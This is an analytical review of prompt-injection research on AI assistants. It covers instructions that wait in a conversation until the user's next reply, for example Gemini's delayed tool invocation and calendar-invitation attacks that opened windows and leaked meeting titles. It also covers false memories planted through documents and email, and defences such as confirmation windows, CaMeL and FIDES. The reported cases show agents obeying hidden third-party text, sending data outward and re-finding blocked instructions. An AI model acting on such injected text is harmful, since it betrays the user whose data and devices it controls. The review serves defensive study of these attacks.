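| DeepSeek-V3.2 (experimental) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 2 |

Schwarz concludes that GPT-4o is very likely to write the code once it has identified the target. That conclusion rests on one session, so the 95% confidence interval is 21% to 100%. The overall rates are also too uncertain to rank the models. With 50 sessions per model, the interval is roughly 2% to 16% for DeepSeek and under 1% to about 10% for the other two.

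The rates were low mostly because Schwarz had concealed the direction well. In 140 of the 150 sessions, the model never identified the target, so it had nothing harmful to act on. None of the models pointed out the concealed direction during the first stage, so a developer would have had no warning at that point.

The test shows that a direction from one turn can lead to harmful output in the next, but it doesn't measure the effect of waiting. To measure that, Schwarz would have needed to compare it with a test in which the concealed direction and the request for code arrived together. The text also came from the user, as in most of Schwarz's tests, and text from a third party's document might have had more or less influence.

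### A rule for the whole session

In the test of session rules, Schwarz stated the rule openly and got very different results. One message proposed a rule linked to an ordinary word, a later message used the word, and a final one asked the model to remove the rule. The sensitive rule called for code that would send a confidential file to an outside server. A harmless control used the same steps with a rule that called for a beginner's program that prints a greeting. Schwarz again ran 50 sessions per model for each version.

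| Outcome | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive rule: model agreed to keep it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sensitive rule: took effect | 32% | 0% | 100% |
| Sensitive rule: model confirmed removal | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Harmless rule: model agreed to keep it | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Harmless rule: took effect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless rule: model confirmed removal | 100% | 100% | 50% |

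GPT-4o applied the harmless control rule in every session, so its 0% for the sensitive rule is unlikely to mean that it had lost track of the rule by the time the word appeared. All three models could carry a rule forward and act on it later, but they differed in what they did when the rule called for something dangerous.

The control doesn't show that GPT-4o's response depends on who made a rule. Schwarz proposed both rules as the user, and a model should normally follow a harmless rule from its user. GPT-4o may have resisted the sensitive rule because stealing a file is an obvious harm. A rule to copy an outside address on messages with attachments looks much more like the harmless control, and GPT-4o might well have followed it. A test of whether the source matters would place the same ordinary rule in the user's message in some sessions and in a retrieved document in others.

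DeepSeek never agreed to keep the sensitive rule, yet it acted on the rule in 16 of 50 sessions. GPT-4o showed a harmless version of the same mismatch, agreeing in 17 sessions but acting in all 50. Schwarz counted only clear promises as agreement, so some of the other replies may have been vague or conditional. Still, the rule was in the context whether or not the model agreed to it, and an application that watches for a model to acknowledge a new rule would have missed all 16 of DeepSeek's harmful outputs.

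The same mismatch makes the removal figures hard to interpret. Schwarz counted a removal as successful if the model said that the rule was gone or had never applied, and did not use the word again to test whether the rule still worked. DeepSeek's statements had been a poor guide to its behaviour when the rule was introduced, so its 100% removal rate is weak evidence that the rule had stopped working. The original message was still in the conversation, because asking a model to forget a message does not delete it.

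Gemini 2.0 Flash produced harmful output in 2% of sessions in the two-stage test and in 100% here. Concealment probably explains much of the gap, since the model had to uncover the instruction in the two-stage test but could read the rule directly here. A single success rate for "delayed attacks within a conversation" would hide this difference.

### Gradual framing and caches

There is much less evidence for gradual framing. Schwarz describes a simulation in which a model received a document to keep for later. Further messages stressed the document's importance, and the document influenced the model's answer to a vague request much later. Schwarz's summary table lists this pattern as having empirical support, but Schwarz reports no number of trials, success rate or comparison for the simulation. Schwarz mainly uses results from other experiments, including the two above, to argue that small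 influences could add up.

Schwarz's warning about cached text, mentioned earlier, is openly theoretical and has no tests behind it.

To measure gradual framing, researchers would have to show that spreading the text out matters. They could deliver the same passages all at once in one group of conversations and over 20 turns in another, then make the same final request in both. Schwarz suggests another check, removing the suspect passages from the history and running the final request again. A changed answer would show that those passages had influenced it. Other researchers have begun to test related attacks. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, includes objective drifting, in which outside content moves an agent from a harmless goal to a malicious one.

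### When a user's reply looks like permission

The best-known public cases of a waiting instruction involve Gemini, Google's assistant. In late 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an instruction could wait in the chat until the user's next message and then make the assistant call a tool. He named this delayed tool invocation. *Google Gemini*, an early post on his blog Embrace The Red, treats unwanted tool calls of this kind as a confused deputy problem.

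Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes how Rehberger used the technique in late 2024 to change what Gemini remembered about its user. Gemini normally avoided certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, and this protection seemed to cover the tool for saving memories. Rehberger uploaded a document with a hidden instruction and asked for a summary. Gemini's summary included a condition under which it would save some invented facts about the user, followed by a friendly question. Gemini saved the facts only after the user gave an ordinary answer.

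The safeguard apparently failed because it treated the two turns separately. In the first turn, Gemini was reading an untrusted document, so the memory tool was blocked. In the second, the newest text was a real message from the user. By then the instruction was part of Gemini's own earlier reply, and the user's answer seemed to approve it. The user had agreed to hear more about the document's subject, but the outsider had chosen what that agreement would trigger.

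An authentic reply therefore proves only that the user said something. It counts as permission only if it refers to the action the assistant is about to take and the user knows that it does. The integrity rule described earlier would also have blocked the memory tool during the second turn, because the document was still among the inputs.

Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, disagrees because people give short, ordinary answers in nearly every conversation. But for the attack to work, the user also had to open a hostile document, overlook a strange sentence in the summary and miss the message Gemini displays when it saves a memory. Schneider believes users rarely notice this message but gives no data. Rehberger reported no success rate, so the dispute over likelihood is unsettled.

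Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. According to Techzine, Google had responded to earlier attacks by restricting the links that Gemini could display, which closed the known route for stealing data but left delayed tool invocation possible.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

The impact rating looked less convincing once researchers had reached more powerful tools. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using their own accounts. In most attacks, they put the instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. The attacker needed the victim's email address and, depending on the victim's settings, perhaps some earlier contact.

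Gemini had protections that should have kept such an instruction from reaching other tools. An orchestrator assigned work to specialised agents, each with a private working context. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so a calendar agent that read a hostile event title could not call the agent that controlled the user's home.

The calendar agent had to report the user's events, and its report included the title, so the instruction entered the orchestrator's conversation and stayed there. When the user made a routine reply, the orchestrator started the home agent, which it was allowed to do. The researchers used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. With other invitations, they made an Android phone join a video call and sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server. Isolating the agents from each other had blocked an immediate attack, but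 not one delayed until the orchestrator's next turn.

The study lists 14 scenarios, though not all were new demonstrations. The one on long-term memory relied on Rehberger's work, and the researchers inferred from their email attack that a self-spreading worm was possible. They rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, but in their own list the figure is 10 of 14, or 71%. They adapted the rating scale from the car industry and reported no success rates over repeated attempts. The study's videos show that the attacks could work on a commercial product, which matters more here than the exact percentage.

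Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed in the study, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but said it had extended user confirmations to risky operations involving a user's files and mail, other apps or connected devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

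These changes had some effect. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, reports that Gemini's voice assistant refused every attempt by a researcher to use the older form of delayed tool invocation. But the researcher then found that an attacker could still mislead Google's check about what the user had agreed to. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks.

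### Asking the user to confirm

Rehberger recommends that an assistant ask for confirmation before every sensitive action once untrusted text has entered the conversation. This addresses the main weakness because the requirement still applies after the turn in which the assistant read the text. However, an assistant that starts the day by reading email would have to ask before every sensitive action until the conversation ends.

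The SafeBreach result suggests that a chat reply is a poor way to confirm an action if an outsider can influence the conversation. Ordinary code could instead take details such as the file name and the recipient's full address from the pending tool call and display them in a separate window. The user would press a button that approved only that call. Text in the conversation could still make the model propose a bad action, but it could not change what the window displayed.

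The user would still have to read each confirmation request. Suppose the office assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. A hostile request will appear after 250 days on average, and by then the user may be approving requests without reading them. A developer can reduce the number of requests by exempting common actions, but an attacker can target those actions. Confirmation also works badly when the injection has corrupted a fact the assistant relies on. If the user has asked to send a contract to a client, they may not notice a plausible but wrong address in the confirmation window.

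Xu and colleagues observed both the benefit and the drawback of caution about outgoing messages in one model, GLM-5, although their attacks were stored in memory rather than in the conversation. When a saved note contained an instruction to send something to an address that looked external, GLM-5 often asked the user first and sent nothing without an answer. It acted on 44% of the notes it had saved, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same caution also made GLM-5 worse at ordinary tasks. The experiment doesn't show how many of the requests a busy user would have approved.

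Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and an undo button. Both interrupt the user less than a confirmation prompt does. But a countdown is useless when the user has left the room, and an undo button that can close an opened window still can't retrieve a contract that has been sent. The researchers left the countdown out of their estimate of how much risk their proposed defences would remove, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. They included confirmation prompts, even though these have the same drawback. Their estimate that the attacks would become "unlikely" is a judgement about how hard the defences would be to bypass, not a test result.

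### Clearing the conversation

Starting a new conversation removes a waiting instruction unless the application has saved it elsewhere. Leong uses this to separate attacks that wait in the conversation from those that wait in memory. His experiments discard the conversation between sessions, so any instruction that still takes effect must have come from memory.

Clearing the conversation also removes useful text. A user who has spent an hour explaining a contract negotiation would have to explain it again. Users also can't be expected to know when to start over, since they may see no sign of a waiting instruction. An application could clear the conversation automatically after each task, but it would need a way to detect where one task ends and another begins.

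Automatic clearing would also have come too late for the Gemini attacks, which needed only the user's next reply. Clearing the context before every reply is impractical because the model can't interpret an answer such as "the second one" without the question before it.

A more selective approach is to remove only the outside text once the assistant has finished with it. Schwarz recommends deleting contaminated passages in this way. The application would also have to remove everything derived from them, including the assistant's own summary, so it would need a record of where each passage came from. Users would notice the loss when they asked a follow-up question about the document, because the assistant would have to reopen it, and that would bring the injected instruction back.

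### Checking remembered text again

An application can keep the conversation and recheck old text before relying on it. The simplest approach is to leave the checking to the model, but this has worked poorly. Xu and colleagues told three models that they could inspect and edit their stored notes and challenge anything suspicious. None of the models changed or deleted any entries over five later sessions. Labelling the stored text as untrusted also rarely changed what a model did with a planted note. Both measures reduced attacks mainly by making models less likely to save the text, which doesn't help in a conversation, where the application keeps everything automatically.

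General warnings had mixed effects. Cautionary principles in the system prompt stopped all the delayed attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its score for completing the user's tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. With the same principles, the success rate of attacks through memory on Qwen3-235B rose from 52.8% to 72.2%. Xu and colleagues argue that warnings and labels reach the model as text alongside the planted instruction, so their effect depends on which text the model follows.

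A separate checker avoids some of this competition but adds delay and expense. Checking the full history at every turn is especially wasteful. If a conversation has *n* turns of *L* tokens each, checking each turn once takes *nL* tokens, while checking the whole history every turn takes *Ln*(*n* + 1)/2. For 20 turns of 1,000 tokens, the first method takes 20,000 tokens and the second takes 210,000. The application can avoid most of the extra checking by running the checker only before a sensitive action. Schneider also warns that a strict checker will block legitimate context and make the assistant less useful.

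The checker also needs to do more than judge whether old text looks hostile, since a waiting instruction may look as harmless now as it did when it arrived. Nassi and colleagues propose running the request both with and without the outside data, and asking the user for confirmation if the resulting actions differ. In the Gemini case, nothing in the run without the calendar title would have prompted the assistant to open a window after a routine reply. The comparison works only if the application also removes from that run any reply in which the assistant repeated the title.

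The comparison roughly doubles the work for each request it covers, and many legitimate requests would fail it. If the user asks the assistant to add the deadline in a client's email to the calendar, the action should depend on the email, but the application would still ask the user to approve it. This adds to the prompts that the user has learned to approve. Nassi and colleagues did not test how often this would happen.

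## Injected content kept in long-term memory

A note that the assistant saves to long-term memory outlasts the conversation, and in later conversations it looks like something the assistant knows about its user.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes a fact about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split the process into three steps. An application writes something to memory, later retrieves it, and then uses it in a reply or an action. If *M* is the stored memory and *U* is the user's request together with any attached document, the write step is

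*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

where *W* is the part of the application that chooses what to save. In a later conversation the user makes a new request, *U*′, and the assistant produces

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

where *R* selects memories and *G* is the language model. The outsider's document is part of *U* but not of *U*′, so it can affect the later answer only through memory.

In assistants such as ChatGPT, the model itself saves memories by calling a tool. Other applications use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. The manager may run after the assistant has replied, so a safeguard that checks only the reply would miss what the manager saves. To retrieve memories, some applications pick those closest in meaning to the request, some use another model to choose, and some put every memory into the context window.

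Suppose the stranger's email mentions that the user likes copies of signed contracts to go to an outside archive. An accurate note would attribute this claim to an unknown sender. But memory entries are short and mostly describe the user, so the assistant may save only that the user sends signed contracts to the archive. Without its source, the claim looks like the user's own preference. When the user next asks the assistant to send a contract, it may also send a copy to the archive, because an assistant with a memory is supposed to follow saved preferences.

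The attack works only if all three steps succeed, so a study can report a very high success rate for one step even though the whole attack rarely works.

### Four routes into memory

An outsider can get content into an assistant's memory without telling it to remember anything. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes by which agents write to memory, and only one depends on an explicit instruction in the outside text.

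A second route is a standing instruction in the system prompt, such as one to save anything relevant. An attacker can use it to get the agent to save a false fact or a made-up record of how it once completed a task. The third is compaction, in which the application summarizes a long conversation and keeps the summary. A claim that appears in several places may survive because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill. If outside text added a harmful step to the task, that step becomes part of the skill. An agent that refines its skills may then treat each error-free run as evidence that the step belongs there.

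Dash and colleagues tested these routes on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 cases. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. After each attack, a second model checked whether the harmful content was in memory. The researchers then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the content affected the answer. Their "attack success rate" measures only whether the content was written to memory, so the table labels it accordingly.

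| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used once written | Hermes: written | Hermes: used once written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
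| Harmful step in a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so most of the difference must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves memories more readily and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make an agent's memory useful also make it easier to poison.

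The exact rates may not carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also put the hostile text in a block labelled as outside data and told the agent not to trust it. Real agents would usually get such text from a tool, often without a label, so the test could understate the risk.

Filters built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Its overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62% when it was adapted to memory attacks.

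### Written, retrieved and used

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each of the three steps on six models. For the write step, they made 700 pairs of an ordinary document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 pairs, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand, and what an agent did in the other 200, such as where it uploaded files. A write counted only if the saved text kept the attacker's meaning.

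For the later steps, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. The table shows write rates for models that save their own memories, and how often agents acted on a false memory in their context when the request was related to it.

| Model | Written: conversation goals | Written: action goals | Acted on once retrieved: action goals |
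|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The paper's best-known result, the 60% to 89% range in the last column, includes only cases in which the application both wrote and retrieved the false memory. It also covers only requests related to that memory. When the request was unrelated, agents acted on the memory between 6% and 17% of the time.

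Retrieval also depended on the subject of the request. When a separate model chose which memories to load, it picked the false one for 94% to 98% of related action requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why each step needs its own figure. The model rarely saved a false memory from the action set. The paper's text gives 15 successes in 200, although the 6.5% in its results table corresponds to 13. Yet the model acted on 60% of the false memories that the researchers placed in its context. Multiplying its rates for the three steps gives an overall success rate of about 4%. The model was protected almost entirely by its refusal to save false memories, so it could be much more exposed in an application where a different component saves memories and is easier to fool.

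Pulipaka and colleagues also report that, with related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversation cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of action cases, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. These whole-attack rates are better for judging risk, though they still assume that the user opens the hostile document and later raises the right subject.

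Write rates depended on the application as well as the model, so a single rate reported for a model partly reflects the software around it. All six models did better when a separate manager handled memory, and GPT-5.5's rate for conversation goals fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

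The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is. Claude's rate here was far higher than in the main test.

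System-prompt rules against saving memories from outside documents worked for some models and failed for others. An automatically improved set of rules cut Kimi K2.6's write rate for conversation goals from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the attacker adapted to the defence. The same rules kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0% even against the adapted attack. The rules still let the models save memories when users asked directly, so they are more practical than a rule that blocks every write.

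### Storing an instruction and acting on it

A model can store a hostile instruction and then show no sign of it for many runs. Leong tested 29 endpoints (models offered over the internet) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first of four sessions, the user asked the agent to look up the firm's compliance rules and save them. The document collection contained a fake memo that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside auditor. The next two sessions were unrelated, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft email about a project.

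Leong separately scored whether the attacker's address was in memory after the first session and whether the agent ever emailed that address. Most of the endpoints that stored the address also emailed it. Seven did so in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the address but never emailed it in 40 runs each, which looked like a sign that they could store a bad instruction safely.

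But the follow-up described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 leaked in every run, covered all three models. The last request in that follow-up contained three project updates and an instruction to the agent to send the email.

| Model | Address in memory, first test | Saved as a plain instruction, first test | Leaked when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
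| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

In the first test, these three models sent only one email in 120 runs, and it went to the project team. They had no project news to send and had not been asked to send any, so their zeros don't indicate whom they would have copied in. Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. It changed both conditions at once, so it cannot show which one mattered.

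The wording of the saved note seems to matter as well. In the follow-up runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where it had saved a plain instruction to forward email. It never leaked in the other 23, where memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that keeping the model's doubts in the summary may prevent harm later.

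In most runs, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the save tool without storing anything the attacker could use, and they never stored the attacker's address. This supports the earlier suspicion that Li and colleagues' count of writes may be too high. Several of Anthropic's larger models saved the address in a few runs, but only as part of a security warning.

Leong had to replace an earlier set of results because of a bug in the memory tool. The tool had saved a label but discarded the rule, so models had nothing harmful to recall and looked safer than they were. GPT-5.1 leaked in 10 of 10 runs with the bug fixed and in none of 10 when Leong reintroduced the bug. He reran all 29 endpoints in October 2026. An even earlier test had found no leaks in 210 runs, but the document collection had been empty, so the models were never exposed to the attack.

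The corrected experiment still made it easy to plant content in memory. The collection held three documents, two of them hostile, and most searches in the related defence tests returned all three. The user also asked the agent to save the rules it found. The tools were simulated, and no email left the test system. The results are therefore most useful for comparing models and defences in the same setting. They cannot show how often the attack would work in a firm with thousands of documents.

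### Why most defences failed

In a separate experiment, Leong compared six defences on nine openly available models. Each model had 40 attack runs and 40 harmless runs with each defence and with no defence, for a total of 5,040 runs. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The last column leaves out two models whose behaviour changed when Leong retested them.

| Defence | What it does | Nine models | Seven models |
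|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Two input filters | Check the user's request | 88.9% each | 100% each |
| Small classifier | Checks retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model | Checks retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules | Added to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The input filters could not have worked, because they examined only the user's request and the attack was in a document. The two document filters scanned the fake memo, but neither flagged it in 360 attack runs. One was a classifier that Leong had built from only 60 examples, and the other was a very small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. A version with 7 billion parameters also failed to flag the memo every time.

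Three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the memo in 50 of 50 trials, with no false alarms in 50 trials on ordinary compliance documents. So the document filters probably failed because their detectors were weak, not because the filters were in the wrong place. However, the trials used one memo and only ten ordinary documents, and an attacker could revise the memo until it passed.

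The security rules told agents not to send email to addresses that the user had not provided in the current session. All of the improvement came from one model, whose original behaviour did not reproduce. In another test, Leong gave two OpenAI models a more specific instruction to ignore any email rules found in memory. GPT-5.1 followed this instruction in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1 mini in none, so a prompt that protects one model may not protect another.

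Memory Sandbox worked for eight of the nine models because it didn't need to recognise the attack. The agent could still save the memo's rule and see its title in a list, but could not read the rule back. An assistant that cannot read its own notes gets little use from them. Leong's harmless runs did not require memory, so they could not measure this loss of usefulness.

The sandbox also left the same instruction within reach in the firm's documents. When some agents found the recall tool missing, they searched those documents again, found the original memo and followed it. In further tests on Amazon's cloud service, this happened with models from three companies. Mistral Large 3 leaked in 39 of 40 runs despite the sandbox, GPT-OSS-120B in 22 and GLM-5 in 13.

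Leong traced the path in more detail with GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. When the recall tool was missing from the last session, GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs, always after searching the documents again. When Leong removed document search as well, neither model leaked in a combined 905 runs. There were also no leaks in the 295 runs where the recall tool was present but returned nothing, because neither model went on to search. These runs date from before the bug fix, so the exact rates are doubtful, but it is clear from the logs that the instruction came from the documents.

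A defence therefore has to cover every source from which the agent could recover the instruction. If the office assistant deletes a poisoned note but leaves the stranger's email in the mailbox, it may find the same claim the next time it looks for the user's preferences. Deleting one note may also be too little because four of the nine models had usually saved the hostile material under more than one title.

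The 5,040 runs are closer to nine observations of each defence than to hundreds, because nearly every combination of model and defence gave the same result in all 40 runs. Leong also chose the nine models because they were vulnerable, and six came from the same family. The experiment is strong evidence that a badly placed filter fails, but much weaker evidence about how well any defence would protect models in general.

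### From ChatGPT to the 2026 cases

In the first widely known case, in September 2024, Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI closed the route used to send the data, but outside text could still change what ChatGPT remembered. Rehberger later used delayed tool invocation to change Gemini's memory. Dash and colleagues also cite a 2025 case in which Unit 42 poisoned the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications.

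Advertisers also have a motive to plant content in an assistant's memory, even if they don't want to steal anything. In February 2026, Microsoft published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that planting recommendations in memory is practical, and in their own tests commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant. Such an attack may never trigger a suspicious action. If the office assistant wrongly remembers that the user prefers a certain supplier, it will recommend that supplier, and the user may take the suggestion for impartial advice.

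Two studies from July 2026 extended the attack to email. One was GhostWriter, which *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) describes for general readers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker.

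Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of GhostWriter's attempts reached memory, and about 60% on average affected the agent later. Torres and colleagues found that current agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which helps explain the first figure. An agent that saves every email will also save hostile ones. The second figure is a better measure of the danger. The researchers propose stricter rules for saving memories and a check on each memory when the agent retrieves it.

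*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set a harder goal for the attacker. One email had to make the agent save a false memory, not mention it to the user, and behave differently in a later session. The researchers used a real mail server, mixed the hostile email with ordinary ones, and trained a model to write the attacks. They tested 56 cases that the attacking model had not trained on.

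With OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, the full attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and in 75.0% when the user asked it to. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the vulnerability. Scheduled checks were probably more dangerous because the agent often has nothing to report afterward, so the user has less chance to notice a change.

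In one test, the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The full attack's success rate against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent disclosed its actions, which counted as a failed attack. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory still affected its later behaviour in 48.2%. The disclosure helps little unless the user reads it and deletes the memory.

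## Designs that limit what injected text can do

A developer can assume that the model will sometimes obey an outsider, and use ordinary code to limit what happens when it does.

### Planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. If the user asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a colleague, the privileged model plans to fetch the mail, pass it to the quarantined model and send the result. The privileged model never reads the stranger's email, so nothing in the email can make it add a step that sends a contract.

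CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the privileged model writes a short Python program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable. The program can pass a variable to the quarantined model or to another tool without showing its contents to the privileged model. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. The paper calls this property control-flow integrity.

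Even when the program is fixed, whoever wrote the injected text can still influence what the quarantined model writes in the summary. CaMeL therefore also tracks which sources each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Two other teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 user tasks when not under attack. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, got almost the same result with GPT-4o-mini. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own designs, and a small model like GPT-4o-mini may be bad at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. According to *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many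 input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

### Checking labels at each tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers. FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. It adds two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and follows the integrity rule described earlier. The other lists who may read the data, and anything made from several sources may go only to people who may read every one of those sources.

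Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Priya emails Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, emails Alex to ask about them. Alex's assistant reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers of the draft are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the assistant cannot send it to Marco without asking Alex.

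Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. A strict policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its details. A looser one lets untrusted text influence the body of a message but not the choice of recipient.

With only these checks, an ordinary agent would be blocked from most actions as soon as it opened an email. FIDES avoids this by replacing each untrusted passage with the name of a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also read the contents itself, but its context then becomes untrusted.

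Sometimes the planner needs to know a little about the contents. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question whose answer can only be yes or no. A developer may consider one bit of outside influence safe enough to act on. Costa and colleagues did not test this restricted type of answer.

In the main tests, which used GPT-4o, a fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, it never succeeded against either agent. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and the variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

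| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that, with checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent. Without checks, the ordinary agent averaged 84%. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

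The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every injection was labeled correctly. A firm would have to assign labels without knowing where the attacks were. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a result, such as by producing a misleading summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking data.

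### Keeping outside text out of working memory

AgentSys limits how long outside text can influence an agent during a task. Wen and colleagues found that, in tasks with four tool calls, injections against an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time if they arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. They attribute the difference to the agent rereading an early injection before every later decision, though the tasks with early injections may have been easier to attack for other reasons.

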